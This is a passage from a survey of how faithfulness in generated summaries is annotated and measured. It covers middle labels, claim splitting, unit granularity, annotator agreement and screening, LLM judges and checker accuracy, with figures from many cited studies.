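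Disputed labels also make checkers hard to score. When Bao and colleagues counted "questionable" summaries as errors and "benign" ones as correct, the best checker had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 72% on the same benchmark for a small Qwen model with a newer prompt. The annotators considered some of the "right" answers debatable, so neither figure measures checker error alone.

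### Unsettled claims in benchmarks with two labels

Most benchmarks have no middle label, so claims that the source does not settle are labelled as supported or unsupported. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched 1,749 items from 14 datasets for such claims. Four LLM judges checked each item, and another model kept only the disagreements with the human label in which the judge's argument seemed sound. Pairs of researchers read the remaining 344 items, at about four minutes an item. They found that 159 were ambiguous and 117 were mislabelled, and that the LLM judge was clearly wrong in only 68.

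Outside knowledge was the main problem in 20% of the ambiguous items. In 38%, the source was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, for example when it gave a surname but the claim gave a full name. In 30%, the wording had more than one meaning. Another 10% involved rounding, such as whether a figure of 1000.3 in the source supports a claim of 1000.

Together, ambiguous and mislabelled items made up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered out many unclear statements, balanced the labels, and read only the items that the judges flagged. They would have missed ambiguous claims on which every judge agreed with the human label.

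After Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous items and corrected the wrong labels, MiniCheck 7B fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. They conclude that bad labels distort rankings, which is probably right, but their method may exaggerate the effect. They could remove or relabel an item only if an LLM judge's verdict differed from the original label, which favours models that reason like those judges. They kept the four judges out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to two of them.

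The study also found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted fewer claims that depended on outside knowledge when nine worked examples were added to the prompt. On ambiguous items of this kind, o1's acceptance rate fell from 84% with instructions alone to 53% with the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 56% to 38%. There were only about 32 of these items, but the changes are large. If an evaluator doesn't state a rule for outside knowledge, the judge will still apply one, and that rule may change when the prompt is edited.

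### Finding ambiguity by debate

People often miss that a sentence can be read two ways because one reading seems obvious, and models appear to do the same. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to bring out both readings through debate. They ran four copies of Llama 3 70B as debaters, told half to start from the position that a summary was faithful and half that it was unfaithful, and let them argue for up to three rounds. They then used a separate prompt to have the model read the arguments and label a sentence ambiguous if both sides had a sound case.

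The test used 770 sentences from meeting summaries, 131 of which professional linguists and two expert reviewers had marked as ambiguous. When the model read the debate, it identified ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. With a list of ambiguity types but no debate, it reached 59.3%. Asking it 41 times whether the summary was faithful, and treating a near-even split as a sign of ambiguity, gave 52%, hardly better than guessing. A single model's repeated answers are therefore weak evidence of whether another reading exists.

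Debate is still too imprecise to assign the label, though it could suggest sentences for people to review. If the method were equally accurate on ambiguous and clear sentences, it would flag about 277 of the 770, and only a third of those would be ambiguous. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may need less prompting.

Seventeen percent of these sentences were ambiguous, compared with fewer than 1% in VeriGray. Meetings may be harder to summarize clearly, but much of the gap must come from the definitions, so a reported rate of ambiguity means little without the guidelines used to label it. Koupaee and colleagues count a sentence as ambiguous if it makes an inference that a reader can't trace directly to the source. In one of their examples, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in". Ding and colleagues would look for a class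 such as "implicitly supported" or "fabricated" for that sentence, and keep "ambiguous" for double meanings.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, balanced accuracy rose from 75.6% to 82.6% for a single LLM judge and from 79.7% to 87.5% for the debate method. So some of the apparent checker error is disagreement over claims that have no agreed answer.

### The case for two labels

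Annotators can also use a middle label for any claim they find difficult. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of true and false claims in answers to factual questions, at first allowed a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims. The models used as annotators rarely chose it, yet it caused most of the disagreements. The researchers dropped it and had every claim labelled again as correct or incorrect.

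That decision makes sense for a label with such a vague definition, but it left the claims unsettled. Dentan and colleagues then discarded every answer in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed about any claim, which left 61% of the claims. Two people agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on a sample taken before this filtering and 0.92 on one taken after it. The discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims each, and the remaining answers about 4.3.

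Benchmark builders can discard this many claims because they need clean test items and can choose which to keep. Someone evaluating a summarizer can't discard two fifths of its claims, especially when the losses are mainly in its longer outputs. MUCH also has a different task, which is to judge whether claims are true, so outside knowledge is a legitimate way to decide them. Its questions also came from a set chosen to be unambiguous.

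Another way to keep two labels is to set a default for unclear cases. In *Averaging Bias*, the prompt tells the LLM judge to treat any information absent from the source as unfaithful and, "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." Under this rule, every reader would label the Nicklaus sentence unfaithful. The rule is simple and suits strict uses, but it gives a harmless explanation the same label as an invented claim. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* objects to this in question answering, where methods often label a correct statement a hallucination because the retrieved text doesn't explicitly support it.

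### What the middle classes do to a score

Suppose two systems each produce 100 claims. Of System A's claims, 84 are supported, 4 contradict the source or are fabricated, 11 depend on outside knowledge and 1 is ambiguous. Of System B's claims, 91 are supported, 7 contradict the source or are fabricated and 2 depend on outside knowledge.

| Treatment of the middle classes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
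| Count as errors | 84% faithful | 91% faithful |
| Count as correct | 96% faithful | 93% faithful |
| Leave out | 95% faithful (84 of 88) | 93% faithful (91 of 98) |
| Report separately | 84% supported, 12% unsettled, 4% unsupported | 91% supported, 2% unsettled, 7% unsupported |

System B wins under the strict rule, and System A wins under the lenient one. Only the last row shows the reason, which is that A adds more background and B makes more plain mistakes.

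Real systems' error rates and rankings also depend on which labels count as errors. In the data of Bao and colleagues, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted passage, which placed it fourth of ten models. Counting questionable passages as well raised its error rate to 62% and put it fifth. Counting benign ones too raised the rate to 84% and left it tied for seventh. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-3.5 Turbo until benign passages were counted, which put it below. The summaries were unusually hard and there were only about 60 for each model, so the gaps between neighbouring models are small, but sampling error does not explain the jump from 49% to 84%. In VeriGray, GPT-5's error rate is about 6% or about 21%, depending on whether the middle classes count as errors.

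The right rule depends on the use. In a clinic's notes, a plausible detail that nobody mentioned in the consultation is an error even if it is true. In a news digest for general readers, the explanation of a green jacket may be an improvement. An evaluator can postpone the choice by collecting the finer labels, which can be merged later but can't be recovered from a plain "unsupported". A catch-all label such as Kim and colleagues' "can't verify" doesn't allow this, because it doesn't record what was missing.

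Annotators judge each claim from the source alone, add a link if outside evidence would complete the proof, and write down both readings if the claim is ambiguous. When the aim is to correct summaries, an editor should also reword an ambiguous claim, even if one reading is faithful, because readers won't see the annotator's note and some will take the unsupported reading.

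## Judging a whole summary, a sentence or a single claim

Most studies with human judges have asked each annotator for one verdict on the whole summary rather than one on each claim. This choice affects how well annotators agree and what their labels mean.

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on summaries that averaged at least 150 words. Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation, and another 17 had people evaluate only short summaries. People judged long summaries in the other 44. They judged the whole text at once in 37 of these and smaller units, such as sentences, in only 6. Only 12 papers reported how well the annotators agreed.

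### Whole summaries and clauses

To compare the two approaches, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment for the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. For the overall ratings, three annotators scored each story summary from 1 to 100 and each article summary on a five-point scale. For the finer judgments, the researchers cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three annotators then marked each clause as supported (1) or not (0). The score of a summary with n clauses is the average of these labels:

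summary score = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

F₁ is the label of the first clause, F₂ of the second, and so on. A summary with 17 supported clauses out of 20 scores 0.85.

The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators, a measure of how far apart their scores were, in points out of 100.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
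| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The fall from 18.5 to 6.8 is large, but the two sets of scores were collected differently. The overall story ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators, and the clause annotators also saw highlighted passages from the source. Part of the reduction comes from averaging, because an annotator who makes dozens of small decisions will be too strict on some and too lenient on others, and these errors partly cancel out. A small spread in scores doesn't show that annotators found the same errors. Two people who each reject three of 20 clauses both give a score of 85, even if they reject different clauses.

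Overall ratings and clause-level scores ranked the systems in the same order, so overall ratings may be enough to compare a few very different systems. Clause-level scoring gave narrower confidence intervals from the same number of summaries. It takes more work, but annotators could reduce this by judging only a random part of each summary. Krishna and colleagues expect less benefit for short news summaries, since a one-sentence summary has only two or three clauses.

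*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on the labels themselves. The study took accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model, and divided the text into sentences and, separately, into simpler claims. Three clinicians compared each of the 13,290 resulting statements with the patient's notes, taking nearly two and a half minutes per judgment on average. They agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences in the model's text, but on only 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences in the doctors' text.

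Splitting sentences into claims also made more of the doctors' text possible to judge. About a fifth of their sentences were fragments, instructions or otherwise not clear statements, compared with 0.4% of the claims extracted from the same text. But there were 2.2 times as many claims as sentences, and agreement improved less on the statements that matter most, those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". For these statements in the doctors' text, agreement was 33.2% for claims and 32.1% for sentences, a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 6.7 for all statements. In the model's text, the figures were 34.0% and 31.4%, a gain of 2.6 points, compared with 3.8. Agreement is low here partly because the selection leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. Still, splitting seems to have done little to help clinicians agree on which statements were unsupported.

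### Minimum and mean

If faithful sentences are labelled 1 and unfaithful ones 0, the strict rule that one error fails a summary amounts to taking the minimum of its sentence labels. Taking the mean gives partial credit instead. *Averaging Bias* gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one error, which has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers suspected that annotators who give a single label often call such a summary faithful because most of it is.

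Most benchmarks contain only that single human label, so the researchers had five open-weight LLM judges label every sentence. For each judge, they computed the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels and tested which correlated better with the human labels.

If annotators reject every summary that contains an unfaithful sentence, and the judge scores each sentence correctly, the minimum sentence score always equals the human label and their correlation is 1. The mean score correlates less well because it gives different values (0, 0.33 or 0.67 for three sentences) to summaries that these annotators would reject. If the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the annotators were probably not applying this strict rule.

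This reasoning fails if the judge makes too many mistakes, because they distort the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm in a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the mean only from 1 to 0.67. The table below uses the paper's formulas to show how much error the test can tolerate in a simple case where annotators are strict, every summary has three sentences, and each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being faithful.

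| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation of the minimum with human labels | Correlation of the mean with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The two correlations are equal at an error rate of about 15%. At higher error rates, the mean has the higher correlation even though the annotators are perfectly strict, so the test can't show whether annotators are strict.

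For the real benchmarks, the researchers calculated that a judge's error rate had to be below 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and below 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, which is mostly answers to questions and other text written from retrieved documents. On DiverSumm, which has longer summaries of varied texts, and HaluEval, another news set, any error rate below 50% was acceptable. They estimated the judges' error rates by labelling the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand. Every estimate was below the limit, but the samples were small. The researchers write that the confidence intervals were below the limit too, but in their detailed results all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend above 17.5%. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, had an estimated error rate of 12% on that benchmark, with an interval from 4% to 22%.

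### What the test and the audit found

The researchers also audited summaries that looked mislabelled. In each benchmark, they reread up to 25 summaries that humans had labelled "faithful" but that contained a sentence all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean correlated better | Qwen3-32B: minimum, mean | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 10 of 13 |
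| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 24 of 27 |

The two benchmarks with uniform results are poor evidence about how people judge summaries. HaluEval's builders assumed, without human judgments, that the summaries published with the news articles were faithful, and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sampled "sentences" were fragments produced by the sentence splitter. If a judge rejects a meaningless fragment, the minimum sentence score drops to 0, however careful the human annotator was. Two of the judges matched AggreFact-Other's human labels even better under a rule that accepts a text if any one of its sentences is faithful, and annotators are unlikely to have worked that way.

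On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where people did judge the summaries, the results were mixed and the gaps mostly small. This doesn't rule out lenient annotators, because in a simulation with a perfect judge, the two correlations on DiverSumm were equal even when 40% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary that was at least half faithful. The correlation test is therefore inconclusive on the two benchmarks where it is most relevant.

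The audit is more convincing. Across the four benchmarks, the researchers confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. One summary labelled faithful said that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said they were six games from winning the title. Some of the other confirmed errors are website text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. Ding and colleagues would probably class such text as stating no fact. The audit shows that labels for whole summaries miss real errors, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious. On AggreFact-CNN, only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful looked suspicious.

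It also can't show whether annotators missed the errors or noticed and forgave them. In several of the original datasets, annotators already had to mark individual errors, and any summary with a mark failed. Annotators of those datasets more likely missed errors than forgave them because of a lenient overall impression. Clearer instructions might fix leniency, but catching missed errors calls for judging smaller units or adding a second reader.

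The same thing seems to happen within sentences. The researchers took about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled, split them into about five claims each, and repeated the analysis. The mean correlated better than the minimum for every judge on both datasets. One sentence labelled faithful said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". However, of 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, the researchers confirmed an error in only nine (45%), compared with 78% for whole sentences. Splitting further therefore seems to have produced more false alarms.

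### Splitting a summary into claims

Many evaluators now have a language model rewrite a text as a list of short, complete sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a method called Claimify, which has four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and keep the surrounding ones as context.
2. Remove whatever makes no checkable statement, such as an opinion.
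3. Look for wording with more than one meaning, and set the sentence aside if the context doesn't settle which is intended.
4. Rewrite the rest as separate claims, with any words inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

An evaluator of summaries should change the third step, because an ambiguous sentence is something annotators need to see and label.

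Metropolitansky and Larson judge methods for splitting text into claims by whether the original text entails each claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable, and whether each claim makes sense alone. They compared four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to score them, with spot checks by hand. The original text entailed 89% to 99% of the claims, depending on the method. VeriScore had the highest share but captured only 56% of the checkable details, while Claimify captured 88%. Annotators never see the details that a method leaves out, so they can't count errors in those details.

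How finely to split a text into claims is partly arbitrary. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This can be split into one claim for each state, but it can also be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33, depending on the method.

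The choice of unit can change the score considerably. The Ben Nevis summary is one-third faithful when scored by sentence. Its first sentence makes three claims: that two climbers reached the top, that they were from Leeds, and that they got there on Saturday. All three are supported, so scoring by claim raises the result to three out of five, or 60%. The strict verdict is still "unfaithful". Scores based on the share of supported claims are therefore comparable only when every system's output has been split in the same way.

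People and models often split text in similar ways. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. ChatGPT split 48 of the other 66 into more claims than the annotators did.

### Claims that make sense alone

An annotator who sees only "The climb took them nine hours" can't tell who "they" were or what they climbed. Even a claim without pronouns can mislead. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation in another field and reject the claim, although the original sentence was right.

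Missing context can also make a false claim look true. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a text credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the claim no longer mentions football, evidence about another Ann Jansson can appear to support it. In evaluations of summaries, this is most likely when the source documents cover people with similar names.

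The remedy is to add context, but each added detail is another thing that can be wrong. Suppose a program rewrites the sentence about the nine hours as "The climb of Ben Nevis took two climbers from Leeds nine hours". If the source gave the time as nine hours but never mentioned Leeds, an annotator would have to reject the claim because of a detail that belongs to another sentence. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only enough context to identify what the claim is about. To measure the risk, they generated evidence that supported a claim but not the detail added to it. They found that about 2% of claims failed for this reason with a cautious rewriting prompt, and about 10% with a simpler one. They designed the evidence to expose the problem, so such failures should be less common in practice.

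*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) proposes giving the checker the short claim and its context separately, so that it is clear which part to judge. Human annotators could work the same way, with one claim highlighted inside the full summary.

### Links between claims

Splitting can also remove an error. Suppose a summary said, "Two climbers reached the summit because the third had turned back." The newspaper report supports both halves but doesn't connect them. If the splitter produces "Two climbers reached the summit" and "The third climber turned back", the annotator will accept both and miss the unsupported "because".

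Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test for this weakness. They had GPT-4o-mini break 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then retell the events in a different order as if they had happened that way. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

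Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above an altered one, with 50% being chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5% when it checked separate facts and 64.2% when it judged the whole text. Methods that checked one sentence at a time scored between 52% and 57%. Even when it read the whole summary, the model missed many of the alterations. A method that also checks the order of events did better. Annotators can check the order too if their list of claims includes one for each important link between events, such as "Amy's outing with John came before Mike's violence".

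Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that ordinary splitting can also lose links, as well as make references vague, repeat claims and change meanings. Splitting text into the smallest possible facts produced more repetition, while keeping only checkable statements tended to drop context.

### Whether finer splitting helps

Nearly all the evidence on very small units comes from automatic checkers, so it applies to human annotators only by analogy. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) is a partial exception because its crowdworkers judged units smaller than a clause, each a question and answer about one detail of an event.

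How much splitting helps a checker depends on how good the checker already is. Hu and colleagues found that splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker on their test, from 54.8% to as much as 56.9%. It lowered the balanced accuracy of the stronger Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B from 80.0% to between 71% and 77%, depending on the method. *MiniCheck* had reported almost no change for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that the effect of finer claims varies by checker. A strong checker can already handle a compound sentence, so splitting helps it little and gives it more chances to make mistakes.

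More recent work has examined when splitting claims helps. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, had people split 399 complex rumours, with a model's help, and mark the evidence for each part. Splitting improved a model's verdicts significantly only when each part came with its own evidence. When the model received the same full set of evidence with every part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that dividing numerical claims into questions also lowered accuracy, because some questions concerned side issues. However, the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when compound claims were left whole, a model often accepted them even when the evidence supported only part of them.

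The right unit also depends on what the label should measure. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judges that split an answer into claims with judges that assessed it as a whole. When an incomplete answer counted as only partly supported, whole-answer judging was 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, splitting matched or beat whole-answer judging for all four models, by up to three points. The second case is closer to faithfulness, since a summary can omit things without being unfaithful.

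For human annotation, these results favour dividing a summary only until each claim is small enough for the annotator to find the evidence for it. A sentence that combines a date, a cause and a quotation is worth dividing, but "Two climbers reached the summit" can stay whole because the existence of the summit doesn't need a separate check. Annotators should still read the whole summary once to catch any misleading order or connection that isn't visible in the list of claims. The evaluator can then report both the share of supported claims and the share of summaries with no unsupported claims, without asking anyone for an overall impression.

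## Who the annotators are and what they miss

People who judge the same summaries by the same definition can report very different numbers of errors. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found this in *STORYSUMM* while choosing annotators for summaries of short stories. They asked four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, whether each summary was consistent with its story, and counted the summary as faithful if at least three said yes. By that rule, the Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, and four freelancers from Upwork called 64% faithful. The researchers themselves accepted 45%.

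The 32 stories came from two Reddit forums for amateur fiction and averaged 767 words. They were obscure enough that language models had probably never seen summaries of them. Three models summarized each story, which gave 96 summaries of about 139 words each. The comparison of the three groups probably covered only the 33 summaries by the oldest models, because the 64% and 45% figures match the results for those. After further checking, the researchers accepted only 8 of the 33, or 24%, so their own first count had also been too high.

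### Three procedures for the same summaries

Subbiah and colleagues then had people judge all 96 summaries in three ways. In one, three Upwork annotators, each paid $100, labelled every sentence and explained any errors in writing. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.

In another study, three of the researchers acted as experts. They labelled whole summaries and discussed every disagreement until they settled it, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had given the same label to only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked one of two labels at random.

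In the remaining procedure, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork workers recorded whether they agreed with each one, then judged the summary as a whole.

The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if either the sentence annotators or the experts had rejected it. They also reviewed the errors that workers had accepted from GPT-4 and discarded those they considered mistaken. This left 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

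| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by no other procedure | Faithful summaries rejected, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels from three annotators | 35 | 2 | 0, by definition |
| Discussion among three experts | 43 | 4 | 0, by definition |
| Annotators shown GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 | 15 |

Only 20 of the 60 errors turned up in all three procedures. Those 20 tended to concern the main events of a story, while the rest often concerned small details. Only the sentence annotators noticed that one summary kept changing the narrator's pronouns. Only the experts noticed that another summary had a murderer cooking a meal for his victim, when he had cooked it for himself. In a third story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her. The summary says one man did both, and only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions marked this as an error.

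Those workers also accepted claimed errors that were not real. One summary called a character named Hope a victim of a curse. GPT-4 flagged this as an error on the grounds that the curse was aimed at her father, and the annotators agreed, although Hope says in the story that it condemned her to the life she leads. Reading a critique by Claude first did more harm. On the 33 older summaries, four workers who did so had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing, while four workers without any help reached 74%.

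The merged labels can also be disputed, because nobody outside the team reviewed the errors the experts reported. One reported error is a summary's description of "a small terrier named Tomorrow", which many readers would accept. The story says the dog knew that this was his name, but the experts thought readers should infer that he had misunderstood a girl's goodbye.

Some errors probably remain undetected. The experts found 24 of the sentence annotators' 35 unfaithful summaries, or 69%. If the 43 they found in total were also 69% of all the unfaithful summaries, there would be about 63, only three more than the merged total. But different groups are likely to overlook the same details, so the real number may well be higher.

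### Agreement without accuracy

The sentence annotators had a kappa of 0.85, which researchers would normally take as a sign of excellent labels, yet they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The experts eventually found more of them, though their kappa before discussion was only 0.27. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, since the experts judged whole summaries, but they show that agreement is a poor measure of missed errors.

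Kappa measures agreement between annotators without checking their labels against the source, so an error that they all miss counts as agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, 10 obviously and 10 subtly. Two annotators who both flag only the obvious ones have a perfect kappa of 1, even though they missed half the errors.

Annotators can all miss the same error because the same wording misleads them. In one of the stories, a man invites a woman to be his valentine and keeps repeating that her heart is his. At the end he kills her and eats her heart. The summary says he dreams of finding love, which misreads the double meaning, but the sentence annotators let it pass. Adding more annotators of the same kind may not help with such a sentence, while people who work in a different way have a better chance of noticing the error.

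Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a similar pattern in chatbot answers to medical questions. Their annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of sections, mostly that nothing was wrong. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, including 402 on which the annotators had disagreed and another 389 in which only GPT-5 had reported an error. They found errors in 703 of the 834. On average, only 17% of the annotators who had read one of these 703 sections had flagged it. GPT-5 had flagged 75% of them and missed the other 173.

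These annotators judged whether answers were true, rather than whether a summary matched its source. The medical experts also read the comments of whoever had reported an error before making their final decision, and those comments may have persuaded them to confirm some of the errors. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because both called nearly everything an error.

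The same doubt applies to corrections of older benchmarks. When Atasoy and colleagues had people settle conflicts between LLM judges and existing labels on the news dataset QAGS-C, the share of examples counted as hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. The reviewers mostly sided with the models, especially when a model quoted the disputed words and gave a reason. Many of those corrections are probably right, but the curse on Hope's father shows that a specific, well-argued objection can also be wrong.

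### Checkers scored against incomplete labels

Errors that annotators miss distort the scores of automatic checkers. Subbiah and colleagues tested several checkers, and the best was the claim-by-claim method from *FABLES*, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Labels used as the right answers | Balanced accuracy of the best checker | Balanced accuracy of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence annotators only | 67% | 69% |
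| Merged labels | 65% | 86% |

The checker appears to match human experts when judged by the sentence annotators' labels alone. The merged labels show a large gap between the checker and the experts, but they exaggerate it because the experts helped create those labels and every error the experts reported counts as real. This objection applies less to the checker's own record. When the checker called a summary faithful, the summary was also faithful according to the sentence annotators' labels 78% of the time, but according to the merged labels only 51% of the time.

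Other checkers did worse. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 58% when asked for a single verdict on the whole summary. The merged figure for faithful summaries was 37.5%, but a small MiniCheck model labeled 18% faithful, and Mixtral, prompted to reason first, labeled 97% faithful. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges would probably do better. But when the labels are incomplete, a better judge can look worse, because any real error it finds counts as a false alarm if the annotators missed it.

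### Recruitment and screening

Researchers had doubts about crowdsourced faithfulness labels before StorySumm. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of question on Mechanical Turk. Workers either rated each summary from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least faithful of four. Where most summaries were good, agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.04 for ratings and 0.16 for picks. Picking also gave steadier scores for whole systems. When the researchers split the workers into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at 0.88 with picks and 0.46 with ratings. On a news dataset with more varied summaries, the correlation exceeded 0.90 for both methods.

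Picking the best of four summaries may be enough to rank systems, but it can't show whether even the best one contains an error. Individual judgments were also unstable. When 43 workers repeated their work a week later, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. All of them had at least 500 approved tasks on the site and an approval rate of 98% or more.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried stricter screening in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They trained 200 Mechanical Turk workers with examples, had them restate the instructions in their own words and asked them to judge three summaries. One of the texts told workers to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 workers failed this check. 26 workers did well enough to continue, and 12 of them completed a longer test of 40 summaries. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12.

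Screened workers agreed with each other far more than unscreened ones (an alpha of 0.53 versus 0.08) on a later task that compared summaries with a reference summary. On 50 questions, the screened workers' answers had a rank correlation of 0.03 with expert judgments, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval includes both strong disagreement and strong agreement, so the comparison doesn't show whether the screened workers were right.

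Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found a kappa of 0.07 among Mechanical Turk workers who met only minimal requirements, even after the researchers threw out work with poor written explanations. Workers who labelled more items were more accurate, either because they learned or because careless people left early. Two of the researchers labelled the items where language models disagreed with the original label. Their kappa was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards. An evaluator should report the earlier figure, because the two labels are no longer independent after discussion.

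### Controls that can reveal missed errors

Common quality checks are better at catching careless annotators than careful ones who overlook something. To join the StorySumm project, applicants had to correctly label all four sentences in a summary of a ghost story. One sentence contained an invented promotion, and another was only commentary. The test showed that those who passed understood the rules, but they went on to miss 25 unfaithful summaries. A harder test would include errors that earlier annotators had overlooked.

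The evaluator can also mix claims with known answers into the ordinary work. If an annotator catches 12 of 20 hidden errors, the evaluator can roughly estimate how many other errors that person misses, which agreement figures can't show. The hidden errors need to resemble real ones. Cecil and Freedman wrote some of their medical questions to provoke a false answer, and in 35 sections neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported the expected error.

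Written reasons let someone else check a label, and they allowed Subbiah and colleagues to merge three sets of errors. But their sentence annotators had to explain only the sentences they rejected, so accepting a sentence was always quicker. An evaluator worried about missed errors could also require a supporting quotation for each accepted claim, or at least for the most important ones, though this slows the work.

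A second reviewer should see some claims that everyone has accepted. If Cecil and Freedman had reviewed only disagreements between people, they would have left out the 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged. The reviewer should also work without seeing earlier verdicts, as the annotator who checked sentences for *Averaging Bias* did.

For long or difficult sources, researchers often choose annotators more selectively. Kim and colleagues recruited people who had already read the novels. *LongNovel* used 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature. They did trial annotations first and had to identify the faulty sentence and explain the error. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.82 for errors in the order of events to 1.00 for wrong numbers.

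### When to use a subject expert

Specialists know more than other readers, and they may also apply a different standard. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an LLM judge compared clinical notes with 100 doctor-patient conversations. Under a strictly literal standard, it flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated, while trained clinicians flagged 10.4%. The judge rejected diagnoses such as acid reflux disease and peptic ulcer, which the clinicians thought the conversation justified. With instructions that allowed clinical inference, it came within 1.3 points of the clinicians.

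The clinicians were accepting inferences that depend on medical training, not finding errors that the judge had missed. Ding and colleagues would probably place many of these inferences in the class for outside knowledge. An evaluator who hires clinicians without a rule on which inferences to accept will therefore get a lower error rate than one who hires readers who take the text literally, even if both groups read equally well.

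Experts also differ on what to mark. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes three annotators who reviewed the same clinical summary. One objected that it left out the patient's gastric bypass, and the other two objected to the dates of medical visits. An omission can be dangerous without being unfaithful, so annotators need a separate label for omissions.

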